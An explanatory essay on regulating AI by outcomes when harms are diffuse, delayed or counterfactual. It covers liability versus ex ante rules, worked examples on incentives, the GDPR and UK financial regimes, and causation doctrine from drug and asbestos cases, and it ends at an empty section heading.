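# Regulating AI by outcomes when harms are diffuse, delayed or counterfactual

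## What it means to regulate by outcomes

Outcome-based regulation sets a result that a firm must achieve or avoid and leaves the method to the firm. The standard example is a limit on a power station's sulphur dioxide emissions, which the owner can meet by burning cleaner coal, washing the exhaust gas or running the plant for fewer hours. Lawyers and economists usually call such a rule a performance standard. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, gives the usual argument for these standards in The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, which is that each firm can look for the cheapest way to reach the goal. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2002) traces the idea back to the Code of Hammurabi and cites a Clinton-era executive order that told US agencies to set performance objectives wherever feasible.

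*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes governing artificial intelligence by outcomes. Governments would set the required outcomes, and banks, social media platforms, carmakers and employers would buy oversight from private regulators, which the government would license and audit against those outcomes. (Hadfield is a legal scholar; Clark works at the AI company Anthropic.) The paper's first examples include the frequency of fraudulent transactions that a system approves and the accident rate of self-driving cars. Regulators can count those events, but it is much less clear how they would count a gradual loss of skill among people who rely on AI, a decline in the quality of public reasoning, or an attack that a safeguard prevented.

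### Four instruments

A government that wants to protect people from a dirty power station has alternatives to the emissions limit. It can write a design rule, which orders the owner to install a particular kind of filter. It can write a management rule, which orders the owner to study how the plant might cause harm, then write, carry out and revise a plan to prevent it. Coglianese and Lazer, in *Management-Based Regulation*, define this type as one that directs firms to plan towards public goals while leaving them flexibility in how they reach them. Or the government can rely on liability after harm, ordering nothing in advance and letting the neighbours sue when they fall ill.

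*Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (Coglianese 2019) sorts regulations into four types by whether they require an action or a result, and whether they target one contributor to the problem or the whole problem.

| | The law commands an action | The law commands a result |
|---|---|---|
| **Aimed at one contributor to the harm** | Design rule: install this type of valve | Outcome-based rule: emit no more than this much sulphur dioxide |
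| **Aimed at the harm as a whole** | Management rule: run a safety programme and review it regularly | Liability or general duty: keep the workplace free from recognised hazards |

Design rules and management rules are both process rules. A firm complies by doing the required things, whatever happens afterwards. This matters when reading AI law, because officials often call management rules "performance-based" even when they require no particular result. Process rules already dominate AI law. For example, the central duty for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act is a continuous cycle of risk management, which *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) classifies as a management rule.

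The emissions limit applies to sulphur dioxide as it leaves the chimney, though the gas harms people's lungs some distance away. The limit works because an instrument in the chimney can measure the gas continuously, and because scientists can estimate how much illness a given exposure causes. Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead report that even in pollution control, regulators sometimes understand the link between exposure and illness poorly. The "outcome" in an outcome-based rule is therefore usually a measurable event that comes before the harm, and how well the rule works depends on how closely that event is linked to it.

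It is uncertain how well these rules work in practice. Coglianese and his co-authors found few empirical studies in 2002, and in 2019 he still reported a shortage of systematic evidence on the advantages of any of the four designs. In economic terms, the choice among the designs depends largely on who holds the information and whether the firm could pay for the damage.

### The chain an outcome-based rule depends on

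For an outcome-based rule to change what a firm does, five things have to happen.

1. **Definition.** The law says which result counts as harm, precisely enough that two inspectors would usually agree about a case.
2. **Observation.** Someone sees the harm and has a reason to report it.
3. **Measurement against a baseline.** The baseline is the level of harm before, or without, the AI system. Human drivers crash and human loan officers misjudge people, so a count of a machine's errors means little by itself.
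4. **Attribution.** Someone shows that a particular system or firm caused the harm.
5. **Timely penalty.** The penalty arrives while the firm can still change the conduct that led to it.

Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead give a shorter list of requirements: an agency must be able to specify, measure and monitor performance. The other requirements are easy to meet for a power station's chimney. It has one owner, the gas comes out while the station is running, and the legal limit is an absolute number, so regulators don't have to estimate what would have happened without the station.

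Some AI harms are nearly as easy to regulate by outcomes. One example is a lender whose model wrongly refuses a loan because it relies on a variable that stands in for race. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination in lending, so the harm has a legal definition. The applicant learns of the refusal because the lender must announce its decision within 30 days of a completed application. *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), also requires the stated reasons to be the ones the lender's scoring system actually used. An investigator can find a baseline by running the same application through the model without the suspect variable, or by comparing approval rates among otherwise similar applicants. The comparison can show unequal treatment, but it is limited in what it can prove about mistakes because nobody learns whether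 a refused applicant would have repaid. Attribution is simple too, since the CFPB requires the notice to carry the lender's name and address. Borrowers have five years to bring a civil action, according to the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)* (2011), and the lender will normally still be in business.

The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025) describes a real case that followed roughly this course. The office alleged that Earnest, a student loan company, used a model that included the average default rate at an applicant's college, which made the company more likely to penalise Black and Hispanic applicants than white ones. Earnest paid $2.5 million to settle and agreed to stop using the variable. No court had tested the allegations, and some of them concerned process. The office said that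 Earnest had never tested its models for unequal effects and had sent applicants inaccurate denial notices. An inaccurate notice breaks the chain at observation. Lending is an easy case largely because process rules force lenders to produce the evidence.

A political decision can also break the chain at its first link. For decades the federal lending regulation included an "effects test", under which a practice with a discriminatory effect could break the law even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. The CFPB removed the test from 21 July 2026. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a law-firm blog, reports that fair-housing groups and others are challenging the change in court, with written arguments due to continue into January 2027. In the meantime, statisticians can still measure unequal refusals, but an unintended disparity no longer counts as a violation under the revised regulation.

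### Where the chain breaks

*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) criticizes AI regulation in general for assuming that regulators can identify, list and reduce harms by linear reasoning. The lending case suggests this criticism is too sweeping, since the assumption holds well enough there. The assumption does fail for three kinds of harm, and notation helps to show how.

Y₁ is what happens to a person with the AI system, and Y₀, the counterfactual, is what would have happened without it. The harm is the difference Y₁ − Y₀. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, but for a loan application, rerunning the file comes close to supplying the missing one.

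**Diffuse harm** is harm spread thinly over many people, so that each loses little or cannot show a loss. If a chatbot raises the chance that its users believe some false claim from 50% to 50.5%, then among 100 million users, half a million more people believe it. None of them can tell whether the chatbot is the reason, so nobody complains and the regulator does not see the harm. The regulator would need to compare two groups of about 157,000 people each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

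Even a grave injury to a known victim can be hard to attribute if the exposure is common and the injury has many possible causes. Coglianese and Crum discuss a London coroner's finding that social media contributed to the suicide of a 14-year-old girl, and they accept that a precise causal relationship is difficult to establish in any individual case.

**Delayed harm** becomes visible only long after the conduct that caused it. Trainee doctors who read every scan with AI assistance may never learn to read one alone, and their hospital might discover this only ten years later, when the system goes down. By then the developer will have replaced the model many times, and a five-year limit like the one in lending law would have expired. Participants in the 2002 workshop that Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead summarise had seen a similar problem in industrial safety, where the effects of a firm's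 decisions sometimes took years to appear. By then so much else had changed that it was hard to credit or blame any one decision.

**Counterfactual harm** is harm that did not happen because a safeguard prevented it. If a model refuses to help someone plan a poisoning and no poisoning takes place, the refusal may have prevented it, or the person may have been idly curious or lost interest. A regulator sees the same outcome in each case. Similarly, a firm with excellent safeguards and a careless firm that had a lucky year both report zero harms. The regulator cannot observe how much harm would have occurred without the safeguards.

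Regulators of pipelines and nuclear plants face this difficulty because disasters are rare. If attacks occur at random at a steady rate, ten years without one are still compatible, at the 95% level, with an underlying rate of about 0.3 a year, or roughly one every three years. In The Regulatory Review's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2017), Coglianese and Thomas Menzies explain that management rules for such industries do not require a proven reduction in major accidents, which would be particularly difficult to demonstrate.

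### Proxy measures

When regulators cannot measure a harm directly, they usually count something else as a proxy. Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead give the example of counting unplanned shutdowns at nuclear plants. A shutdown is not itself dangerous, but a plant that shuts down often may be having problems. One agency at their workshop rated firms on such indicators, asked a firm to propose corrections after two "risky" ratings in a row, and took more control of facilities as their risk level rose. Some participants recommended choosing indicators that appear well before the final harm, to leave time to intervene.

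Possible proxies for AI harm include reported incidents, safety test scores, the computing power used to train a model, and completed audits. Sulphur dioxide is a good proxy because evidence links it to illness. An AI proxy needs similar evidence. Without it, a firm can improve the number without reducing the harm, even without the fraud and "teaching to the test" that Coglianese lists among the pitfalls of performance standards.

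Coglianese and Crum would regulate AI mostly through management rules, which they call leashes, rather than fixed outcomes. Where harms are ill-defined or hidden, they think this may often be the only practical option. They cite research showing lower toxic emissions in US states that required firms to plan for pollution prevention, and fewer foodborne illnesses after regulators required food companies to write safety plans. That is real evidence, but it comes from fields where researchers could count the emissions and illnesses afterwards. A regulator can enforce a management rule without measuring harm, but finding out whether the rule worked still requires measuring it.

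### Why AI makes each link harder

Outcome rules are harder to write for general-purpose AI systems than for single-purpose ones. An AI-assisted brake does one job, and Coglianese and Crum (2025) see no reason to exempt it from the test other brakes must pass. A large language model has no fixed list of jobs. Their paper, *Regulating Multifunctionality*, gives the example of a restaurant that uses a model to take orders and pass them to the kitchen. If the restaurant then lets the model answer questions about allergens, an error could kill a customer, and a standard for order-taking would not cover that error. Hadfield and Clark, who favour outcome rules, agree that engineers cannot anticipate and test every use. The problem shrinks when a firm builds the model into a narrow product. A tool that only checks legal citations could have an error limit, whatever general model it runs on.

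Attribution becomes harder because several organisations usually stand between the people who make a model and the people it affects. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes a supply chain with a developer, who trains the model, one or more deployers, who adapt it for a purpose, a user such as a bank, and a recipient, who experiences the result but had no part in producing it. The developer knows the model's weaknesses but not how the bank will use it, and the bank may never hear of those weaknesses because suppliers keep them confidential or have not noticed them. Some faults arise only when components from different suppliers interact, so no single firm made the mistake.

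Lending law avoids much of this by putting the duty on the lender. Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft funded, object to placing the entire burden on any one party, because that party would be liable for things outside its knowledge and control. They would keep the regulated user primarily responsible and give the other firms a share according to their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent the harm. This is fairer, but it makes outcome-based rules harder to enforce if the regulator must prove each firm's share before anyone pays.

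Fast adoption makes AI's effects harder to measure because it leaves fewer unexposed people to compare with users. Coglianese and Crum quote a 2024 estimate of "hundreds of millions of weekly users" for large language models. People who avoid a popular tool also tend to differ from its users in other ways, and they are still indirectly exposed if their newspapers, teachers and colleagues use it. Comparing the present with the years before chatbots avoids these problems, but it mixes the effects of chatbots with those of every other change since then. A regulator could preserve a comparison group by requiring firms to release a feature to randomly chosen users first, but this has to be done at the time of release. Taking the tool away later is a poor substitute, because people who stop using it after three years are not in the same position as people who never had it.

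## Penalties after harm or rules in advance

A government can let injured people sue a firm after it causes harm, or it can order precautions in advance. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, set out the standard comparison of these approaches, which he calls liability and regulation, in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). An outcome-based rule is a hybrid, because a regulator enforces it but the penalty depends on a result. Much of what weakens lawsuits therefore also weakens outcome-based rules.

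### Four factors

Shavell compares penalties after harm with rules in advance by asking who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

Liability often has the advantage that the person taking a risk knows more about it than a regulator does. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell gives the example of someone chopping down a tree that might hit a neighbour's garage. No agency could know the odds in that particular case, so it makes sense to let the person cutting decide and make him pay for any damage. Regulators may have better information where judging the risk takes medical, epidemiological or ecological expertise. Reed and colleagues doubt that regulators know, or could find out, enough about how individual firms use autonomous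 systems to prescribe the right precautions. Regulators may be better placed to detect diffuse harms. A chatbot company has the logs of its users' conversations, but a health or education agency can survey a whole population, including people who never use the product, which makes it easier to detect a small average change.

Ability to pay matters because a firm cannot lose more than it owns. A company with $5 million in assets has no more to lose from causing a $100 million disaster than a $5 million one. Shavell mentions hotel fires, dam collapses and nuclear accidents as cases where the loss can exceed the assets of whoever caused it. Reed and colleagues note that the firms deploying an AI model are often smaller than its developer. Insurance can fill the gap if insurers can price the risk. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster to Estimate Its Costs*, points out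 that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. That would produce a cost estimate before a disaster, though the estimate would depend heavily on the scenarios chosen.

Firms may escape a lawsuit because victims cannot trace the harm to its source, because the harm appears only after many years, or because it is so dispersed that no single victim would find it worthwhile to sue. Shavell, writing in 1983, had pollution and carcinogens in mind, and gave the example of a person with lung cancer who cannot tell whether the cause was the workplace, medical X-rays or nothing in particular. The same obstacles apply to diffuse and delayed AI harms, and the difficulty of proving causation in court adds to them.

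Liability costs less to administer than regulation because courts act only after someone is hurt, whereas inspectors must check compliance even when no one is. Shavell returned to this point in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (2012). In the extreme case where proper care prevents all harm, liability costs nothing to administer, while regulation still costs something. This advantage disappears when harms are tiny and numerous. A hundred million people who each lost two dollars could spend far more on separate lawsuits than they would recover.

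### A worked example

Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and cuts the chance of a $10 million harm from 20% to 5%. Expected harm falls by $1.5 million, from $2 million to $0.5 million. This is more than the precaution costs, so it is worth taking for society, and a firm that always had to pay for the harm would take it.

Now suppose courts hold the firm liable only 40% of the time. Its expected bill is $0.8 million without the precaution and $0.2 million with it. The precaution saves the firm $0.6 million and costs $1 million, so the firm declines. The firm's saving is

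(p₀ − p₁) × q × min(D, A)

where p₀ and p₁ are the chances of harm without and with the precaution, q is the chance that the firm is held liable, D is the damages, and A is the firm's assets. The 1983 model has the same structure, with damages equal to the harm.

Courts could make up for the missed cases by raising the damages. Dividing the $10 million harm by 0.4 gives damages of $25 million, and the precaution then saves the firm 0.15 × 0.4 × $25 million = $1.5 million, which equals the precaution's value to society. But the firm has to be able to pay. With $15 million in assets, it would save only $0.9 million and would still decline the precaution. It needs about $16.7 million in assets before the precaution saves it as much as it costs.

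Setting the right award also requires knowing that courts catch 40% of cases, and nobody knows that share for a diffuse harm. If the share is actually 4%, the right award is $250 million, and an award of $25 million saves the firm only $0.15 million. Many legal systems also restrict damages that exceed the victim's loss.

Delay weakens the incentive even when the firm is certain to pay. If the harm takes ten years to surface and the firm discounts future money at 8% a year, a $10 million bill counts as about $4.6 million today. The precaution then saves the firm about $0.7 million, which is less than it costs, so the firm declines it. A government that discounts at 3% would value the same harm at about $7.4 million and the precaution at about $1.1 million, so it would still want the firm to act.

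A rule that orders the precaution avoids all of these problems, but it also applies to firms that don't need it. Suppose half the firms in an industry could cause $10 million of harm and the other half only $5 million. For a firm in the safer half, the precaution costs $1 million and prevents $0.75 million of expected harm. For one firm of each kind, the rule gains $0.5 million on the riskier firm and loses $0.25 million on the safer one, a net gain of $0.25 million. Liability that always worked would gain $0.5 million, because only the riskier firm would take the precaution. Liability that works 40% of the time gains nothing, because neither firm would take it.

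Shavell's numerical example has the same pattern. Each firm could cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, and a regulator who cannot tell the firms apart requires them all to spend $86.12 on care, the amount that suits the average firm. Liability does better than this rule when firms have $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of being sued, and also at $70,000 and 65%, but the rule does better at $60,000 and 50%.

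Shavell also shows that combining regulation with liability is often best. When firms have assets of $80,000 and face a 90% chance of suit, the regulator can lower the required spending to $70, because fear of lawsuits makes all but the firms with the least potential for harm spend more. When assets are $60,000 and the chance of suit is 50%, liability no longer adds anything, and the best standard goes back up to $86.12. He thinks actual law very roughly follows this logic, because a firm that obeys safety regulations can generally still be sued, but he adds that interest groups also shape the law.

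The model's implications for AI conflict. The harm that one AI system can do varies enormously with its use, as in the restaurant example, and this variation favours liability. But when harms are diffuse and delayed, the chance of a lawsuit may be close to zero, which favours rules. To set a good standard, the regulator in the model must know the average harm and how much each extra precaution reduces its probability, so it has to guess if nobody has measured the harm.

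### The case for responding to observed harm

People who prefer to wait for observed harm before regulating point out that existing law already covers many harms involving AI. A lender that uses a model to discriminate is still discriminating, and a company that uses a chatbot to defraud its customers is still committing fraud. They also argue that rules about speculative harms lock in the mistakes of the people who wrote them.

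The EU's Digital Services Act, passed in 2022, rests on the assumption that one user supplies content and another requests it. Platforms now offer tools that let users generate posts with the platform's own AI. Reed and colleagues cite legal scholars who argue that the user and the platform produce such posts jointly, which would put them outside the Act. The UK's Online Safety Act has a broader definition but a similar gap. When Ofcom, the communications regulator, investigated the platform X over illegal AI-generated images, it could examine how X handled the risk that users would encounter them, but not how the standalone Grok service created them. A rule aimed at the illegal image itself would not have depended on which service made it, so these cases support outcome-based rules as well as caution.

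Reed and colleagues make a similar complaint about the EU's AI Act. A requirement that suits credit scoring may be wrong for content moderation, and the Act misses risks that nobody anticipated in 2024. An official can check that a test took place or a document exists without judging the quality of either. Whether the checks improve safety depends on how well the drafters predicted which processes would prevent the harm.

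Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, takes a position between waiting for harm and prescribing rules in advance. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* reports that he would begin with transparency laws, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, because overly prescriptive legislation could become "safety theater". The disclosures would provide evidence for binding rules later.

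Liability can discourage innovation, as opponents often say early rules do. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, start from the fact that courts make errors. Firms that cannot predict when they will lose a lawsuit may never enter a market, and society loses if their inventions would have been worth more to the public than to the firms. In that situation, it can be worthwhile to gather information about risk beforehand and set safety standards. The argument applies to AI only to the extent that regulators can gather useful information in advance, which is the point in dispute.

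### The case for acting first

The opposing argument is that some AI harms are systemic, hard to litigate and sometimes irreversible, so a government that waits for proof will act too late or not at all.

AI could cause systemic harm in finance, for example. Sheldon Mills led a review of AI for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) warns that firms using the same few models may start to behave alike. Lenders might all withdraw from the same group of customers at once. Each lender could have a lawful reason, and a customer who sued one of them would not address the cause. Mills recommends that the FCA build its own AI tools to look for such patterns across firms, since no single firm can see them.

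Litigation depends on victims knowing they have been harmed. Mills expects AI agents to make thousands of small financial decisions on a customer's behalf, and he warns that customers may lose money before they notice. A hidden charge of a few pounds a month is a diffuse harm even though it is measurable in principle.

The case for rules in advance is stronger when harm is irreversible, because a payment made afterwards may not repair the damage. Transformer makes a related argument against Amodei, who expects "powerful AI" within one or two years. If he is right, collecting evidence first and legislating later may leave governments too little time.

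The two sides disagree mostly about what to infer when nobody has recorded any harm. An absence of complaints is a good reason to wait if victims would notice and report the harm, but it is nearly worthless as evidence if the harm would go unnoticed, because there would be few complaints either way. One part of the Mills Review recommends that the FCA monitor general-purpose chatbots that fall outside its remit and intervene on the basis of evidence, with a focus on "observed consumer harm, market distortion or regulatory arbitrage". That would work for a chatbot that steers people into bad loans, but not for one that slowly made people worse at judging loans for themselves, unless the FCA set out to measure that effect.

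Rules in advance do not remove the measurement problem, however. In *Regulating the Risks of AI*, Margot Kaminski finds that risk regulation, which makes firms assess and reduce risks before harm occurs, works best on problems that are easy to quantify and poorly on the rest. It can also present policy choices as technical ones. An assessor might call a risk "acceptable" without any open debate about who should bear it. Risk regulation usually assumes that people will adopt the technology, and it rarely compensates those who are injured. The light version that governments apply to AI also lacks the feedback that lawsuits provide when injured people alert the authorities to problems nobody had foreseen.

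Kaminski's objection is serious for diffuse and delayed harms, because both tools handle them badly. Rules in advance handle them less badly, because a court needs to know whether a particular firm harmed a particular person, while a regulator setting a standard needs only an average effect over a population. A large enough study could estimate that effect even if nobody could name a single victim. Such a study is expensive and slow, but it is possible, and one study can serve a whole industry.

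Another option relies much less on identifying the firm at fault. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue for a broad portfolio of defences in which resilience, now the most neglected, becomes central. Resilience means that institutions can absorb harm and recover from it. A hospital that makes its doctors read some scans without AI can cope when the system fails, whoever caused the failure. The three expect AI to transform society, but at a pace limited more by people and organisations than by the technology's abilities. Two of them, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), count even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. If they are right about the pace, institutions will have time to adapt.

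Resilience is attractive for diffuse harms because it does not require attributing them to a particular cause. But the hospital pays for it, rather than the company whose product made the precaution necessary, so resilience alone gives developers no reason to make a less harmful product. Kapoor and colleagues also want better evidence on how AI's abilities affect society, and a hospital would need some of that evidence to know which skills to preserve.

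### Two outcome-based regimes that already cover AI

Governments can build on existing rules to regulate AI by outcomes. Reed and colleagues describe both European data protection law and UK financial conduct regulation as outcome-based, and regulators in both fields have had to decide what to do when a machine rather than a person fails to meet the standard.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) makes the organisation that controls personal data responsible for results, such as processing the data lawfully, openly and for a stated purpose, and requires it to be able to show that it has achieved them. This reverses the usual burden of proof in a lawsuit, which falls on the injured person. Reed and colleagues conclude that a controller cannot escape responsibility by blaming an autonomous system, because choosing to use the system was itself a decision about how to process the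 data.

Data protection authorities have taken the same view. In March 2023, Italy's authority temporarily banned ChatGPT because it included personal data in its answers without a legal basis. French, British, Italian and Greek authorities held Clearview AI responsible for collecting over three billion images of faces, although Clearview has contested the British case in the tribunals. The Dutch tax authority had used a scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. It argued that no human had decided to discriminate and that the fault lay in a model it poorly understood, but the Dutch data protection authority rejected this defence.

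These cases show that regulators can enforce results against organisations that use AI. But the results concern how an organisation handles data, which an investigator can check from its systems and records. Italy's authority did not have to show that ChatGPT had left anyone worse off. Like the sulphur dioxide limit, the GDPR targets something that comes before the harm. No comparable measure exists yet for lost skills or worse public reasoning.

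UK financial regulation comes closer to judging firms by the harm itself. The FCA's Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, including fair value and communications that customers can understand. The Senior Managers Regime makes named individuals answerable for their part of the business. Mills sees this personal accountability as a safeguard against firms that would treat fines as a cost of growth. Applied to the worked example, it gives a manager who could lose their career a reason to take the precaution even when the company's expected fine is small.

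Mills found the regime sound and recommended keeping it. He tested it against five roles that a person might play as AI takes on more of the work:

| Human role | What the AI does | Consumer Duty | Senior Managers Regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Serves as a tool | Works | Works |
| Collaborator | Shares the task | Works | Works |
| Consultant | Recommends, and the human decides | Works, with questions about fair value | Works if humans challenge the AI |
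| Approver | Prepares actions for the human to authorise | Consent and understanding harder to show | Oversight harder |
| Observer | Acts continuously within set limits | Outcomes difficult to show | Meaningful control difficult to show |

The problem in the bottom rows is measurement. Firms stay accountable throughout, but Mills expects them to find it harder to show that customers understood what was happening or received fair value. For example, when an AI sets a different price for each customer, a regulator may struggle to tell helpful personalisation from overcharging, because there is no common price to compare against.

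The regime also covers only activities that require the FCA's permission. In a survey of more than 5,000 consumers for the FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026), about 26% said they trusted general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice, and few knew that the usual routes to compensation would not apply. Mills recommended that the FCA review this boundary within three to six months of July 2026.

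Regulators must also decide how good a result to demand. Reed and colleagues suggest that, until better measures exist, an AI system should perform at least as well as a human would in the same situation. That is a sensible baseline for a single decision, such as a loan or a diagnosis, but it is less useful for diffuse harm. A chatbot that gives slightly misleading answers to 100 million people might match a human adviser on each answer and still mislead far more people than any adviser could.

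Reed and colleagues argue that both regimes are less strict in practice than their wording suggests. Regulators publish guidance on how to comply, and their enforcement policies state or imply that a firm that followed it will only have to fix the problem going forward. Regulators also expect firms to manage risk mainly through internal governance, which can reduce failures but not eliminate them, so a severe penalty for an isolated failure is hard to justify. Together, they say, these practices turn an absolute duty into something like "due diligence", which is stricter than reasonable care but well short of a guarantee.

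If they are right, outcome-based rules gradually become more like process rules. A firm considering the $1 million precaution would mainly ask whether the guidance mentions it. It might also avoid looking too closely for harm, since what it finds could be used against it. In *Report issued by the Mills Review*, the law firm A&O Shearman expected the FCA to publish more guidance on AI later in 2026, with examples of good and poor practice.

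The argument rests on regulators' written policies, however, not on a count of the penalties they have imposed. In its policy, the UK data protection regulator promises credit to firms that report their own failures and can show good governance, but it also reserves the right to use its strongest powers immediately in serious cases. Regulators have fined Clearview and banned ChatGPT. They seem most likely to soften penalties where each failure is small and isolated, which is how a diffuse harm looks to a regulator who examines one case at a time.

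## Proving who caused harm spread over many people

Researchers can be almost certain that a product has harmed a population even when nobody in that population can prove that it harmed them personally. Courts faced this problem in drug and asbestos lawsuits decades before anyone raised it about AI.

In an invented example, 10 in every 1,000 people develop depression in a given year, but 13 in 1,000 do among otherwise similar people who use a certain app. Among a million users, about 13,000 will develop depression, compared with 10,000 in a million similar people without the app. That gap is about twenty standard errors, so chance cannot explain it. Even a study with 20,000 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting it. The app has caused about 3,000 extra cases, but those 3,000 people have the same symptoms as the other 10,000, and no medical test can tell them apart.

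Relative risk (RR) is the risk among exposed people divided by the risk among unexposed people, which here is 13/10 = 1.3. The probability of causation is the chance that an exposed person who has the illness would not have had it without the exposure. The usual formula is

(RR − 1)/RR = 0.3/1.3 ≈ 23%

which is the same as 3,000 out of 13,000. In most civil lawsuits in England and the United States, the claimant must show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm, which means a probability above 50%. Each of the 13,000 can offer only 23%. If courts applied the test consistently, all of them would lose, and the company would pay nothing for 3,000 illnesses, which leaves it with no financial reason to prevent them.

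The formula gives more than 50% only when RR exceeds 2, and some American courts have made this a rule. In 1995 a federal appeals court reconsidered the Daubert case, in which families blamed the morning-sickness drug Bendectin for birth defects. The court required evidence that the drug had more than doubled the risk. Such a threshold can make companies pay too little or too much. A company whose product has an RR of 1.9 pays nothing, although the product caused 47% of the illnesses among its users. With an RR of 2.1, the company pays for all of the illnesses, although 48% would have happened anyway.

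### Objections to the formula

The RR is a fair comparison only if users and non-users would otherwise face similar risks. If lonely people are more likely both to use the app and to become depressed, some of the extra cases are due to loneliness. Every estimate also has a margin of error. An RR of 1.3 with a 95% interval from 1.1 to 1.5 gives a probability of causation from 9% to 33%.

A less obvious condition is that the app never prevents the illness, because the formula uses only the net change in cases. Suppose the app keeps 5,000 isolated people from becoming depressed and makes 8,000 others depressed. There are still 13,000 cases and the RR is still 1.3, but the app caused 62% of the illnesses, so it more likely than not caused a typical sufferer's depression.

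Suppose the app also caused 4,000 of the people who would have become depressed anyway to do so several months earlier. The app harmed them, but a count at the end of the year does not show it. Adding them to the 3,000 extra cases makes 7,000 people harmed out of 13,000, or 54%. The epidemiologist Sander Greenland made this point in a 1999 article in the *American Journal of Public Health*, after he and James Robins had shown that population data alone generally cannot fix the probability of causation. The formula gives a minimum, and a court that dismisses every claim with an RR below 2 treats that minimum as the best estimate.

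Claimants carry the burden of proof, so Greenland's objection alone is not enough for them to win. With a floor of 23%, the true figure could be 60% or just 23%, and they would need evidence about how the illness develops to show which is closer.

Critics also object that an RR is an average over a group, while a court has to decide about one person. Evidence about that person can change the odds. The user in the example starts at odds of 3 to 10 that the app caused her illness. To reach better than even odds, she needs evidence that is more than 3.3 times as likely if the app caused it as if it did not. Medical notes showing that her mood fell whenever she used the app heavily, and recovered when she stopped, might be that strong. Someone who used it for half an hour a day and slowly became unhappier probably has no evidence that strong.

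### Remedies from drug and asbestos cases

Courts have relaxed the usual test in a few situations, mostly where an injured person could not tell which of several firms was responsible. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the plaintiff's mother had taken the drug DES to prevent a miscarriage, and the daughter developed a tumour years later. About 200 companies had made the drug, and the daughter could not find out whose pills her mother had taken. The Supreme Court of California allowed her to sue firms that together had a substantial share of the market. Each firm would pay in proportion to its market share unless it could prove that it had not made the pills her mother took.

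Dividing liability by market share is fair when every firm sells the same product, since over many lawsuits each firm pays for roughly the harm it caused. But AI products differ in risk. Suppose two companies have 500,000 users each, 1% of whom would have fallen ill anyway, and their apps have relative risks (RRs) of 1.1 and 1.5. The first company has caused 500 extra illnesses and the second 2,500. Under market-share liability, each would pay for 1,500, so the safer company would pay three times what it should. A court could weight the shares by risk, but it would then need a separate RR for every product, and developers often replace a model within months.

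Chatbot makers also keep account records, so a user, unlike the DES daughters, can usually find out which products she used. Dividing liability by market share would be more useful for people who never chose a product, such as readers of AI-written articles that don't identify the model. Even then, *Sindell* settles only which firm pays. The cancer typical of DES was so rare in young women not exposed to it that few people doubted the drug was responsible, whereas the user with a 23% claim cannot show that any firm made her ill.

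English courts took a different approach in *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002). Several workers had breathed asbestos dust at more than one employer and developed mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs. Scientists could not tell which employer's dust had caused the disease, and the House of Lords held that it was enough to show that an employer had materially increased the risk. In *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), the UK Supreme Court applied this rule to a factory office worker whose job had raised her risk by only 18% above the risk from asbestos in the general environment. Her family won, although the RR was 1.18 and the probability of causation was 15%, lower than in the app example.

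But judges have kept this exception narrow. In *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1988), a hospital gave a premature baby too much oxygen and he lost his sight, but four other conditions could also have blinded him. The House of Lords refused to treat the increased risk as proof that the oxygen had blinded him. In *Fairchild*, the only open question was whose asbestos was responsible, because mesothelioma almost always comes from asbestos. Depression, false beliefs and fading skills all have many unrelated causes, so AI cases involving them look much more like *Wilsher*. If courts did extend *Fairchild* to these cases, the app's owner would have to pay in full for 13,000 illnesses when the app had caused only 3,000.

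Damages proportional to probability come closest to the right total. If each illness costs $100,000, each of the 13,000 receives about $23,000, and the company pays $300 million, the cost of the illnesses it caused. The Dutch Supreme Court approved a similar approach in *Nefalit v Karamus* (2006). A man with lung cancer had smoked and had also breathed in asbestos at work. An expert put the chance that asbestos was the cause at 55%, and his employer had to pay 55% of the loss. With several AI suppliers, each would pay according to the risk its own product added.

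The individual results are odd, because 10,000 people receive money for an illness they would have had anyway and the 3,000 real victims receive less than a quarter of their loss. A larger problem is that someone must first measure the relative risk. A claimant who expects $23,000 will not pay for a study of 40,000 people, and the company has little reason to.

Shares of responsibility also stop adding up to 100% when products interact, as Reed and colleagues warn they may. Suppose a model and the app built on it are each harmless alone but together cause the 3,000 illnesses. Removing either one would have prevented all of them, so each firm is responsible for 100%. Lawyers handle this with joint and several liability, which lets an injured person recover full damages from any responsible firm. The firms then dispute how much each of them owes.

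### The EU's revised product liability rules

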